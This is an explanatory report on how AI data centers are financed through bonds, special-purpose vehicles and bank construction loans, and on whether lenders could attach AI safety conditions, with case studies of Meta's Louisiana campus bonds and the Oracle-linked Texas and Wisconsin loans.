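# Debt finance for AI data centers and whether lenders could require AI safety conditions

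## How AI data centers are financed and how lenders set terms

An AI data center is a building that holds specialized computer chips and the power, cooling and network equipment they need. Companies use it to train AI models and to run finished models for customers. A large campus costs billions of dollars before it earns any revenue, and companies now borrow a growing share of that money. The lenders include banks, bond investors, insurers and lending funds, all of which attach terms to the money they lend. Most of these terms protect repayment, but some set environmental and social standards. Since 2003, many banks have applied a shared set of such standards, the Equator Principles, to the large projects they finance.

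A lender could in theory write a comparable term about AI. Such a safety condition would cover how a company develops, tests, secures or oversees the models that run on the financed equipment, not the building's effects on its surroundings. Whether it would work depends on lender leverage, meaning a lender's power to change a borrower's conduct by granting, pricing, conditioning or withholding credit. That power varies widely with how the data center is financed.

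### How much the industry borrows

The cost of a site depends mostly on its electrical capacity. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, puts the cost at roughly $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for the building alone, and $21 million to $31 million with chips and servers. The newest campuses are planned for a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) or more, so one equipped campus can cost over $20 billion.

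Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and computing companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts projected 2026 spending by the five largest US technology companies at $660 billion to $690 billion, about $450 billion of it for AI infrastructure. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by Cleary Gottlieb, expect combined capital spending of $5.3 trillion from 2025 through 2030, an average of about $883 billion a year. Their estimate was $4.5 trillion before companies reported results for the first quarter of 2026.

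For years these companies paid for their computers out of profits, but some no longer can. In the quarter ending in September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet and Oracle also spent more than they took in.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined the resulting debt in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. It counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such borrowing now makes up about 31% of the investment-grade debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) that non-financial companies issue, up from below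 6% in 2023.

A separate market estimate is lower, at $599 billion by late November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The two totals use different definitions, and the Fed's includes some privately sold securities but leaves out others. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) warns against treating the smaller figure as part of the larger.

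EconoTimes reports estimates of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five hyperscalers' own bond sales in 2026. They sold a little over $100 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Hyperscalers and data center developers together had sold nearly $368 billion in bonds by late October, more than six times the year-earlier amount, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026).

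Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or public bond markets. Figures for it are older and rougher. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) puts outstanding private loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion. That was almost 8% of all private credit outstanding, up from less than 1%. AI-related loans made up about 4% of new direct loans in 2025. Both percentages predate the borrowing of 2026. They also rely on a database's labels for AI, "big data" and cloud companies, so they don't measure data center loans specifically.

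### The kinds of debt

A hyperscaler that pays cash for a data center does not have to meet a lender's terms. If it sells corporate bonds instead, it receives all the money on the day of the sale and promises many investors fixed interest and repayment on a set date. The bondholders rely on the income of the whole company, and any one data center is a small part of that company. The company can usually spend the money where it likes.

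With a construction loan, a bank commits a total at the start and pays it out in stages, called draws, as the building goes up. Lenders typically have limited recourse, so they can claim repayment from the project but only to a limited extent, if at all, from the company behind it. This is a form of project finance, lending that relies on one project's income for repayment and takes that project's assets and contracts as security. Banks remain the usual source of loans for new construction, according to *Structured Finance Is Playing a Key Role* (Coulton, Messina and colleagues, 2026), though they seldom intend to hold the debt for the life of the building.

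Private credit funds lend to the same projects but charge more than banks. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* puts their pricing 1.5 to 2 percentage points above that of bank construction debt. Borrowers pay the premium to get loans faster, to get terms that suit an unusual deal, and to borrow more than banks will lend.

The most distinctive arrangement in AI finance uses a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for a single transaction. The SPV owns the asset and borrows the money, and its debts are separate from those of its sponsors, the companies that set it up. Because it has no other business, its lenders mainly examine the lease to see who will pay the rent, for how long, and what happens if that tenant leaves. These questions are easy to settle when the tenant is a hyperscaler. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack that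 rent out AI chips and data center capacity, often have weaker credit. Lenders may then want a backstop, which is a stronger company's promise to cover part of the loss if the neocloud stops paying.

### One project from land to refinancing

A typical project begins with a developer who finds land and, above all, electricity. Cleary Gottlieb notes that power projects completed in 2022 took five years to get from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than three years in 2008. Once the developer expects to have power, it signs a tenant before construction starts. Under the "triple-net" leases common in this market, the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent, which makes the landlord's income easy to predict.

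The developer then creates the SPV and transfers the land, permits, lease and building contract to it. One or more arranging banks study the tenant's credit, the developer's record, the power supply and the permits, and commit to a construction loan. They keep part of the loan and sell the rest to other lenders, a step known as syndication. The sponsors also put in their own money. As work proceeds, the SPV requests draws on the loan, and the banks pay each one after confirming that the work is on schedule and the conditions still hold.

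Once the building opens and the SPV starts collecting rent, the largest risks have passed, and the SPV repays the banks with cheaper long-term debt. It may sell notes privately to insurers. It may also place the rents from several buildings in a trust that issues bonds in tranches, which differ in interest rate and order of repayment. According to Lichtenberg's account of the Fed's findings, the holders of the riskier tranches include life insurers, funds that specialize in high-yield bonds, and private lending vehicles such as business development companies. A bank that questioned the developer closely at the outset may no longer hold any of the debt.

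| Party | Part in the project | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finds land and power, manages construction | The site during construction, often the building's operation afterward |
| SPV | Owns the project and borrows | The building; in some deals it also owns the chips |
| Tenant | Pays the rent that repays the debt | Use of the chips; the models too, if it develops its own |
| Tenant's customer | Rents computing power | Its own models |
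| Arranging banks | Commit the construction loan and sell parts of it | Release of the construction money |
| Final holders | Own the long-term notes or bonds | Consent to changes in the terms of the debt |

Ownership of the chips varies. A landlord that supplies only a "powered shell" leaves the tenant to bring its own servers, whereas in the joint ventures that White & Case describes, the SPV owns both the land and the servers. Neither arrangement gives the SPV any say over the models. A neocloud tenant may have no say either, because its customer may be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. In that case, the lender has a contract with the SPV, the SPV with the neocloud, and the neocloud with the developer, whose conduct a safety condition would cover.

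### Shadow borrowing

The BIS note describes a common type of SPV in which sponsors put in equity and the vehicle raises debt from private investors. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake and commits to a long lease, or to buying the site's power or computing capacity for years. It may also provide guarantees, such as a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to cover some of the loss if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. According to White & Case, the hyperscaler usually also bears the risk of delays and cost overruns.

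The hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of a large sum upfront, and most of the debt never appears on its balance sheet. In a BIS note, Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov call this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are "economically akin to debt". Bankers told the press that such vehicles were becoming the usual choice for AI data centers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

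The Fed found that seven technology companies had more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion in purchase commitments and guarantees. These are face values spread over many years, and the Fed cautions that they are not directly comparable with debt.

The BIS is concerned about financial stability. Banks give the vehicles funding lines, so problems could spread to the banks if a vehicle failed to refinance, private lenders withdrew, or investors called on the guarantees. The structure also affects lenders' bargaining power. An SPV with a single project needs its lenders far more than a hyperscaler needs its bondholders, so it will accept stricter terms. But because the SPV is the landlord, it can promise something about the models only if its tenant agrees to the same promise in the lease. A hyperscaler is in a strong position to refuse when its good credit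 makes the deal possible.

### The lender's tools

Before signing a contract, a lender can influence a borrower by refusing to lend or by charging a higher interest rate. Refusal has little effect on the borrower if a rival will lend on the same terms. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders charged AI-related companies about 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and other companies 6.1, so at that time these lenders were not charging for any special risk from AI.

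Once the parties agree to a loan, the lender can insist on conditions precedent, which are requirements that must be met before it has to pay out. In a data center loan, these normally include the signed lease, the building permits and an agreement for power. Such conditions give the lender leverage because the borrower is still waiting for the money.

After that, covenants govern the borrower's conduct. These are promises to do, report or refrain from something while the debt is outstanding. ArentFox Schiff lists the usual protections in loans to a developer's holding company, including limits on payments to the owners, "sweeps" that divert surplus cash to the lender, and financial tests the borrower must keep passing. Lenders also receive regular reports and can veto important changes to the main project contracts. The veto may be the most useful precedent for an AI safety condition, because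 it already gives lenders a say over the lease, the one document that binds the tenant. Reporting also matters because lenders need to know about a breach to act on it.

If the borrower breaks a promise during construction, the lender can often stop further draws on the loan, but only if the contract gives it grounds to do so. A bank that has committed to lend breaches the contract if it withholds a draw merely because it has grown uneasy. A serious or uncorrected failure by the borrower becomes an event of default, which also allows lenders to demand early repayment or take the collateral. Lenders usually prefer to negotiate, since few banks want to own a half-finished data center.

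Lenders have their last opportunity to set conditions at refinancing, when the borrower needs new money and any lender may again refuse. By then the borrower's position has improved. Coulton and colleagues describe the long-term notes that insurers buy as having relatively flexible covenants, and they stress that these investors want buildings that already operate. A condition in a bank's construction loan ends when the SPV repays that loan, unless the new lenders also require it.

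### Why a refused draw hurts more than a higher rate

Take a 100-megawatt building that costs $1 billion without chips, which is within Cleary Gottlieb's range. The sponsors contribute $300 million, and banks commit $700 million at 7% interest. From opening day the tenant will pay $10 million a month. (The loan and rent figures are illustrative.)

Suppose the lenders raise the interest rate by two percentage points, the top of the range White & Case gives for the gap between private credit and bank debt rates. On the full $700 million, the SPV would pay an extra $14 million a year out of its $120 million in rent. The sponsors would earn less, but the building would still open on time.

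Now suppose the rate stays at 7%, but the lenders refuse to pay out the last $200 million after paying out $500 million. The contractors stop, and the opening slips by six months. In those six months the SPV would have collected $60 million in rent and paid $24.5 million in interest, leaving $35.5 million. Instead it collects no rent and owes $17.5 million in interest on the $500 million. The delay leaves it $53 million worse off, which is nearly four years of the extra interest it would owe at the higher rate, not counting anything the contractors charge for stopping and restarting.

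If the lease runs for a fixed term from opening day, a late opening also moves the end of the lease back, so the SPV eventually collects the missing rent. But Cleary Gottlieb warns that construction delays can give the tenant a right to terminate and can endanger a hyperscaler's backstop. If the tenant left, the sponsors would have an unfinished building, no tenant and $300 million already spent. A delay would also hurt the tenant, which would have nowhere to install its chips and servers. On the same guide's figures, those cost another $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion for 100 megawatts.

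The lenders have $500 million in the unfinished building and would lose money by stopping work, so the borrower may doubt that they would do it over anything but money. The borrower may also find another lender. If a private credit fund will take over the whole loan at a rate two percentage points higher, the SPV pays the extra $14 million a year and the first lenders can no longer threaten to stop work. A lender's power over the borrower is therefore limited by the cost of switching lenders, which tends to be highest in the middle of construction, when the first lenders already have a claim on everything the SPV owns.

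### Five questions for every loan

How far lenders could impose a safety condition on a given AI project comes down to five questions.

- Who borrows? A hyperscaler has profits, bonds and leases to choose from. An SPV or a neocloud has fewer options and accepts closer supervision.
- Who controls the models? A borrower can promise only what it can do itself or can require of its tenant. The more contracts that separate the lender from the model developer, the more of them would have to carry the condition.
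- Is other money available? Cleary Gottlieb regard power, not capital, as the main constraint on construction, which suggests that a refused borrower can often go elsewhere. That could change. The same guide cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will have to supply $1.5 trillion through 2028, and in the Fed's autumn survey 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May.
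- When can the lender refuse? A bond investor can do so once, at the sale. A bank that pays in stages has further chances, but only if the contract gives it a ground, and refinancing reopens the whole question.
- What have lenders in fact asked for? This is hard to observe. ArentFox Schiff point out that private credit terms are confidential and largely exempt from reporting to the US securities regulator, so the evidence has to come mostly from public bond offerings, from borrowers that file their loan agreements, and from press reports.

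## Meta's Louisiana data center: bonds repaid from a lease

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. On October 21, 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would own the campus through a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The buildings, power, cooling and network links will cost about $27 billion, not including the chips.

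Most of the money comes from bonds. That month a vehicle named Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of debt for the campus, which will have a capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025). The bonds mature in May 2049 and pay about 6.6% a year. An investor's newsletter, findvalue23's *Study*, gives the rate as 6.58%, while CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* gives 6.681%.

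The bond manager PIMCO was the anchor investor, a buyer whose large early commitment supports the sale. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds. Blue Owl supplied a much smaller amount of equity, which ranks behind the debt. Insurance Journal puts the equity at about $2.5 billion, and 李, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, at about $3 billion. Debt therefore supplied around 90% of what Beignet raised.

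The total of roughly $30 billion is well above the funds' 80% share of the building costs, which is $21.6 billion. Much of the difference probably covers interest on the bonds, about $1.8 billion a year, until Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

### How the lease supports the rating

S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own AA- rating. The bonds' rating depends on what Meta has promised. Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on the deal, argues in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating such a bond amounts to rating the lease.

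Meta has agreed to manage construction and pay any costs above 105% of the budget. If the work runs late, Meta still owes the full rent and recovers the difference gradually through credits, according to findvalue23's summary of S&P's analysis. Meta therefore takes on nearly all the construction risk, and Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* gives this as a reason for the A+ rating.

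Meta starts paying rent once the campus opens. Its first leases last four years and commit it to about $12.3 billion in total. It can renew them for up to 20 years, which would extend the rent payments to 2049, when the bonds mature.

But Meta has committed to only the first four years of the lease. Even if all the rent from those years went to the bondholders, Beignet would still owe them more than $21 billion when the four years ended. Clifford Chance notes that rating agencies give little or no weight to renewals that a tenant is free to refuse. Without some further promise, the bonds could hardly have received a rating so close to Meta's.

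That promise is the residual value guarantee. Meta and the venture have agreed on a threshold value for the campus, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, Meta pays the venture any amount by which the campus's value is then below the threshold.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that Meta leaves after four years, when the threshold has fallen to $25 billion. If the campus is worth $15 billion, Meta pays the venture $10 billion, and the venture can also sell or let the campus. If the campus is worth $25 billion or more, Meta pays nothing, because a sale could raise enough. Either way, the venture ends up with about $25 billion or more in cash and property, although it may need time to find a buyer.

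The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation. The lease runs in four-year terms, so that period includes every date on which Meta could decline to renew. Meta also provides the guarantee itself, whereas some weaker tenants rely on backstops from chip vendors.

### How the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet

The accounting depends partly on whether Meta must treat the venture as part of itself. Under US rules, a company generally has to include a venture's debts in its own accounts if it has a large stake in the outcome and also directs the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. Meta says in its annual report that it does not direct those activities. According to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this but listed the decision as a critical audit matter, meaning it was especially hard to audit.

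The decision was close because Meta manages both the construction and the property. S&P said the site's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to include it, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). S&P thought Meta's freedom to leave outweighed that. A long lease would have weakened the argument that Meta could leave.

The short first term matters even more for how Meta must account for its own promises to the venture. According to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), a tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. The tenant records a payment under the guarantee only if it will probably leave and the property will probably be worth less than the threshold.

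A company can fail both tests at once. If Meta put its chance of renewing at 60%, that would be too low to count the later rent, and the 40% chance of leaving would be too low to count the guarantee. When the leases begin, Meta would then record the first four years of rent and nothing for the next 16, although it would almost certainly have to pay either more rent or, if the site had lost value, compensation. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee, but its annual report lists a maximum exposure to the venture of $45.95 billion.

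The rating agencies disagree about how to treat this. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold. Moody's may adjust its own measure of Meta's debt as the leases approach. Its analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". If the agencies counted such deals as debt, Meta would have less reason to use them.

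The short lease term also has a commercial purpose. Moody's puts the useful life of the main equipment at four to six years, so each renewal is also a decision about whether to buy another generation of chips. Meta can reconsider every four years, but the bondholders are committed until 2049. A renewal does not give the landlord an obvious chance to add a safety condition, because a renewal option normally lets the tenant extend on terms already agreed.

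### What the bondholders could ask of Meta

Beignet trains no models and may not own the campus directly. 李 describes it as a holding company on Blue Owl's side, though press accounts often treat it as the joint venture itself. Meta's next such project, in El Paso, Texas, uses a vehicle called Sopaipilla Investor, which holds 80% of the project. 赵 reports in *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升* that an S&P analyst called the El Paso deal almost a copy of the Louisiana one, and that the El Paso bonds have no direct claim on the physical assets. If Beignet works the same way, its bondholders have lent to the landlord's majority owner, not to the landlord or the tenant.

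A safety condition would need to pass through fewer contracts here than in a neocloud's project, because Meta both signs the lease and develops its own AI models. But Meta would have to agree to the condition, and it has other ways to pay for a data center.

Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds in the same month as the Beignet sale and another $25 billion in April 2026, according to 李. It earned $18.8 billion from operations in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), which is about 70% of what the Louisiana venture will spend on the campus. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta is expanding Hyperion to 5 gigawatts, at an estimated cost of more than $50 billion, and that Meta alone owns the expansion.

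Borrowing directly would also have been cheaper. Findvalue23 compares the 6.58% on the Beignet bonds with 5.44% on Meta bonds due in 2053. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $311 million in the first year. The comparison is rough because the bonds run for different periods, but it suggests that Meta values the flexibility and accounting treatment at several hundred million dollars a year. Lenders could bargain over whatever value Meta has left after paying this extra interest. If they asked for more than that, Meta could issue its own bonds at the lower rate and accept the debt on its balance sheet.

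Meta's financial position is less comfortable than it was in 2025. At the end of March 2026 it had $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.7 billion of other contracts it could not cancel, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Its executives have told bankers and fund managers that the company may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars more. The Beignet bonds rose as high as 110 cents on the dollar after the sale but had fallen to about 96 cents by July 2026.

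The El Paso bonds sold that month yielded about 7.5%, and their premium over US government debt was about half a percentage point wider than that of the Beignet bonds on the same day. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) observes that investors' caution showed up mainly in the price, while the structure stayed nearly identical.

Even so, the vehicle found enough buyers to improve its terms during the sale. It had sought $12.3 billion at about 2.875 percentage points over government debt, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* (2026). It raised $12.55 billion at about 2.75 points over.

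### After the sale closes

Beignet's bonds cover the construction period and the 20 years after it, so the deal has no staged draws and no refinancing when the campus opens. The buyers could refuse to lend only before the sale in October 2025.

After a bond sale, a trustee, usually a bank, holds the rights of all the investors on their behalf. Under typical US terms, the trustee has little to do until the borrower defaults. Holders of at least 25% of the debt can then usually demand early repayment, and a majority can direct the trustee. BlackRock's $3 billion was about 11% of the issue, so under those terms it would have needed other holders to join it to do either. Adding a new promise later would require Beignet's consent, and Meta's as well if the promise concerned Meta's conduct.

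A bondholder who dislikes how Meta develops AI can sell, but the sale takes no money from Meta or Beignet. It affects Meta only if enough holders sell to lower the bonds' price and make the next deal more expensive. This gives investors some influence over a company that keeps borrowing, but to use it for safety they would have to coordinate, and Meta would need to know why the price had fallen.

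The disclosed terms that bind Meta concern rent, construction costs, delays and the value of the site. No public account of the deal mentions a promise about how Meta develops, tests, secures or oversees its models. Beignet sold the bonds privately, so the contracts could contain an undisclosed one. Clifford Chance's detailed list of the lease terms that matter to a rating covers topics such as the length of the lease, termination rights, power cuts and transfers to a weaker tenant, but it includes no such promise.

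A safety term in the lease would also be awkward to enforce. If the venture evicted Meta over a breach, it would lose the rent that repays the bonds and have to find another tenant for a 2-gigawatt campus, so the bondholders would have good reason to overlook the breach. A rent increase would penalize Meta without cutting off the bondholders' income, but Meta would have to agree to the increase in advance.

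### Could the anchor buyer have set a condition?

An anchor buyer such as PIMCO negotiates before the sale, when the sponsors still need its commitment and can still change the documents. Today's scattered bondholders did not take part in those negotiations. Clifford Chance calls the lease signing the "high-leverage moment" because the parties can shape its terms then at no extra cost. Meta announced its leases, its guarantee and the sale of debt to PIMCO together, so an anchor buyer could plausibly have raised a point about the lease itself.

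Bond buyers do win changes this way from weaker borrowers. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. However, CleanSpark had fewer other ways to raise the money, and a developer's concession does not bind its tenant.

Meta, the data center's tenant, could have borrowed the whole sum in its own name. It could probably have replaced PIMCO, the anchor buyer, if PIMCO had insisted on an unwelcome term, because other investors soon paid up to 110 cents on the dollar for bonds that had sold at face value. PIMCO also had a lot to lose by insisting, since at that peak each $1 billion of bonds bought in the sale had gained $100 million.

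An anchor investor might still have obtained a minor concession from Meta, such as a promise to send bondholders the safety reports it already publishes. A restriction on how Meta trains or releases its models would have been much harder to get. Either term would have had to be in the contracts by closing, with a penalty the trustee could apply without ending the lease.

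## The $38 billion loan for Oracle's data centers: banks near their lending limits

Banks normally pay out construction loans in stages, which gives them more chances to refuse funding than Meta's bondholders had. In 2025 a group of banks committed about $38 billion in construction loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. Oracle will lease both sites, largely to supply computing power to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

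JPMorgan Chase and the Japanese bank MUFG first committed $22 billion toward a $25 billion campus of ten data centers in Texas, according to FStech's *JPMorgan and MUFG to lead $22bn financing for Vantage Data Centers*. By early September they were leading a debt package that also covered a site in Wisconsin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). The Edge Singapore put the Texas loan at $23.25 billion and the Wisconsin loan at $14.75 billion. Wells Fargo, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, SMBC and Société Générale were among the banks that took portions early on.

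Vantage Data Centers is building both sites, presumably through companies set up to own them and borrow the money. Oracle's rent will repay the debt, but OpenAI controls the models. A safety condition would therefore have to appear in the loan agreement, Oracle's lease and Oracle's contract with OpenAI. At Meta's Louisiana campus, it would have to appear only in the loan agreement and the lease, because Meta is the tenant and develops its own models.

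The banks planned to sell much of the debt to other lenders. By May 2026 JPMorgan, MUFG and others had spent more than six months trying, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026).

### Why the banks ran out of room

A bank limits how much it could lose if any one company failed. The formal borrower in Texas is affiliated with Vantage, but the rent comes from Oracle, so a careful bank counts the loan toward its limit for Oracle, along with its loans for every other site Oracle leases. US law also caps a national bank's loans to one borrower, generally at 15% of its capital, but the limits that caused trouble here were internal, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which draws on the Financial Times. A bank can raise an internal limit if its risk managers agree.

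For example, a bank might be willing to hold up to $5 billion of Oracle risk for the long term. It commits $6 billion to the Texas campus, expecting to sell $4.5 billion of that within months. If it can sell only $1 billion, it still holds $5 billion and has no room to lend for the next Oracle site, even if that project is sound.

Many potential buyers also held as much Oracle risk as they could take, according to EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. The unsold debt then limited what the banks could lend to new AI projects. Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group said of loans this large that "banks very quickly start choking".

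### Selling at a discount and sharing the loss

Some of the banks offered their loans to non-bank investors for less than face value. A bank that sells $1 billion of a loan at 95 cents on the dollar loses $50 million, less any fee it earned for arranging the deal, while the borrower still owes $1 billion at the same interest rate. But arranging banks sometimes reserve the right to raise the rate or tighten the terms if too few investors buy the loan, which would pass some of the cost to the borrower. No public account of the Texas and Wisconsin loans mentions such a right.

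The discounts were larger on another Oracle loan. About 20 banks had lent $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico site that Oracle also leases. In September 2026 banks were quoting that loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. If the banks had sold the whole loan at those prices, they would have lost $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

Banks also approached investors about significant risk transfers, in which a bank keeps the loan but pays others to bear some of the loss if the borrower defaults. For example, a bank holding $1 billion of a loan might pay a credit fund $10 million a year to cover the first $100 million of losses. If the bank then lost $250 million, the fund would pay $100 million and the bank would bear the rest. Because the bank has less at risk, it can make room for new lending.

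Investors usually cover a pool of many different loans this way, but AI loans depend on a few companies, and construction may run late or over budget. Frank Benhamou, a portfolio manager at Cheyne Capital, said investors would expect to be paid more for taking on those risks.

A bank that transfers risk instead of selling the loan is still the lender, so it could enforce a safety condition through its votes and its decision whether to pay each draw. But the fund would probably object if the bank stopped construction over a safety breach and left the fund to pay the first $100 million of losses.

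### The tightening of late 2026

Lenders grew more cautious that autumn. In September, Oracle sent the developer of the New Mexico site a force majeure notice, reserving its right to delay payments because of events outside its control (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*). The project had run into delays over its power supply and opposition from a state official. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

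*银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, 董's summary of reporting by The Information, says that people familiar with the loan thought Oracle would owe the rent even if the site never got power. Even so, three banks that had helped lead Oracle-related financings (Société Générale, SMBC and MUFG) became more careful about data center loans. One banker expected some lenders to seek stricter protections.

On November 5 the Nasdaq-100, an index of large technology companies, fell 6.3%. According to Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, news broke the same day that a bank was auctioning a dozen data center loans worth about $500 million. Press reports later identified the bank as the Dutch lender ING. A bank may sell such loans just to reduce its exposure to one industry, and nobody had said that the borrowers were in trouble.

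Four days later, some banks that had recently been eager to fund AI deals were reluctant to fund more, even with backstops from companies such as Anthropic and Google, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said debt investors' books "have become full".

Lenders pulled back only partly. Nebius, a neocloud, dropped plans for a high-yield bond in October but obtained a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup the same month. On December 1, Asthana (2026) warned in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that competition to finance digital infrastructure was testing lender protections. If lenders were scarce, they would have little reason to compete by giving up protections, so the shortage probably applied to certain borrowers and banks more than to the whole market.

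### QTS declines to pay more

In November QTS, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, tried to raise about $800 million by selling debt privately to investors. It cut the total to about $300 million when investors held back, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half* (2026). Some investors thought the yield was too low, and others had already bought QTS debt in earlier sales and had limited room for more.

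QTS could have offered a higher yield, but Blackstone refused because its companies borrow often and investors would have used it as a benchmark for its other debt. The smaller financing consists of $100 million of seven-year notes, priced at 2.45 percentage points over benchmark rates, and a planned $200 million bank loan.

QTS could refuse because it wanted the money to replace existing bank debt, which could stay in place. If that debt had been due that month, Blackstone would have had to pay the higher yield, find another lender or put in its own money.

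Three months earlier, investors had placed about $23 billion of orders for $3.9 billion of QTS bonds, which paid for a Georgia data center linked to Microsoft, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. The bonds yielded 7.228%, close to what riskier companies pay. The two sales are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that investors were willing to lend to QTS at yields that Blackstone would not always pay.

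### Demands about money and demands about conduct

Lenders asked for a good deal in this period, and nearly all of it concerned repayment.

| What lenders sought or examined | Example | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| A higher return | Buyers paid 98.5 cents on the dollar for CleanSpark's data center bonds (董) | Pay for the risk |
| Gradual repayment | CleanSpark promised to repay part of the principal before the bonds mature (董) | Less debt to refinance at the end |
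| Cash-flow tests | Lenders modeled whether projects could pay in a recession (Reuters) | Interest and principal |
| Firm customer contracts | Lenders checked service duties, deadlines and the customer's rights to cut or end its commitments (Reuters) | The rent |
| Guarantees | Lenders relied on backstops from chipmakers and technology companies, though some later found these insufficient (Reuters) | Payment if the tenant fails |
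| How the models are developed, tested, secured or overseen | None reported | Not applicable |

Loan terms are mostly confidential, so a bank could have asked for an AI safety condition without the press learning of it. But Reuters described the lenders' new concerns in some detail, and the conduct of AI developers was not among them.

The checks on customer contracts come closest to a safety condition, because they show lenders studying the tenant's promises as well as the landlord's. They also show that lenders want fewer circumstances in which a customer can stop paying, so lenders would likely object if a safety condition that allowed someone to suspend use of the chips could also stop the rent. The condition would be much easier to finance if Oracle and OpenAI had to keep paying while they fixed the problem.

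### Whether a shortage of lenders creates leverage

A shortage of lending capacity could help a bank that wanted a safety condition. If the bank had room for one more $2 billion loan and three similar developers wanted it, the bank could lend to one that accepted the condition and give up little income.

A bank that has reached its lending limit for Oracle cannot lend more against Oracle's rent, whatever Oracle or OpenAI promises about safety, so its refusal gives neither company a reason to change its conduct. Only lenders that still have room to lend can bargain for safety conditions. EMARKETER expects private credit funds and insurers to hold more of these loans, partly because capital rules and concentration limits constrain them less. A bank's safety condition would have little effect unless those lenders required it too.

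The shortage also came too late to help the banks add conditions to the Texas and Wisconsin loans. In September 2025, when JPMorgan and MUFG were putting the package together, banks and private credit firms were competing for such deals. By the time buyers became scarce, the banks had already committed the money and could not add a term without the borrower's agreement. The banks also wanted to sell the debt, which gave them another reason to avoid unusual conditions. Each potential buyer would have to understand such a condition and might use it to ask for a lower price.

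Borrowers may be more willing to accept conditions than their complaints about cost suggest. Connor Minnaar, a portfolio manager at Manulife, said many companies cared more about opening capacity quickly than about the cost of financing it. A developer in that position might accept a light reporting requirement rather than spend weeks looking for another lender. It might just as well offer a higher interest rate, which most lenders would find more useful.

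### What happens to leverage when a bank sells

A safety condition in the loan agreement would still apply after lenders sold the debt, and the buyers would acquire the right to enforce it. But a sale would divide the power to enforce or waive the condition among more lenders.

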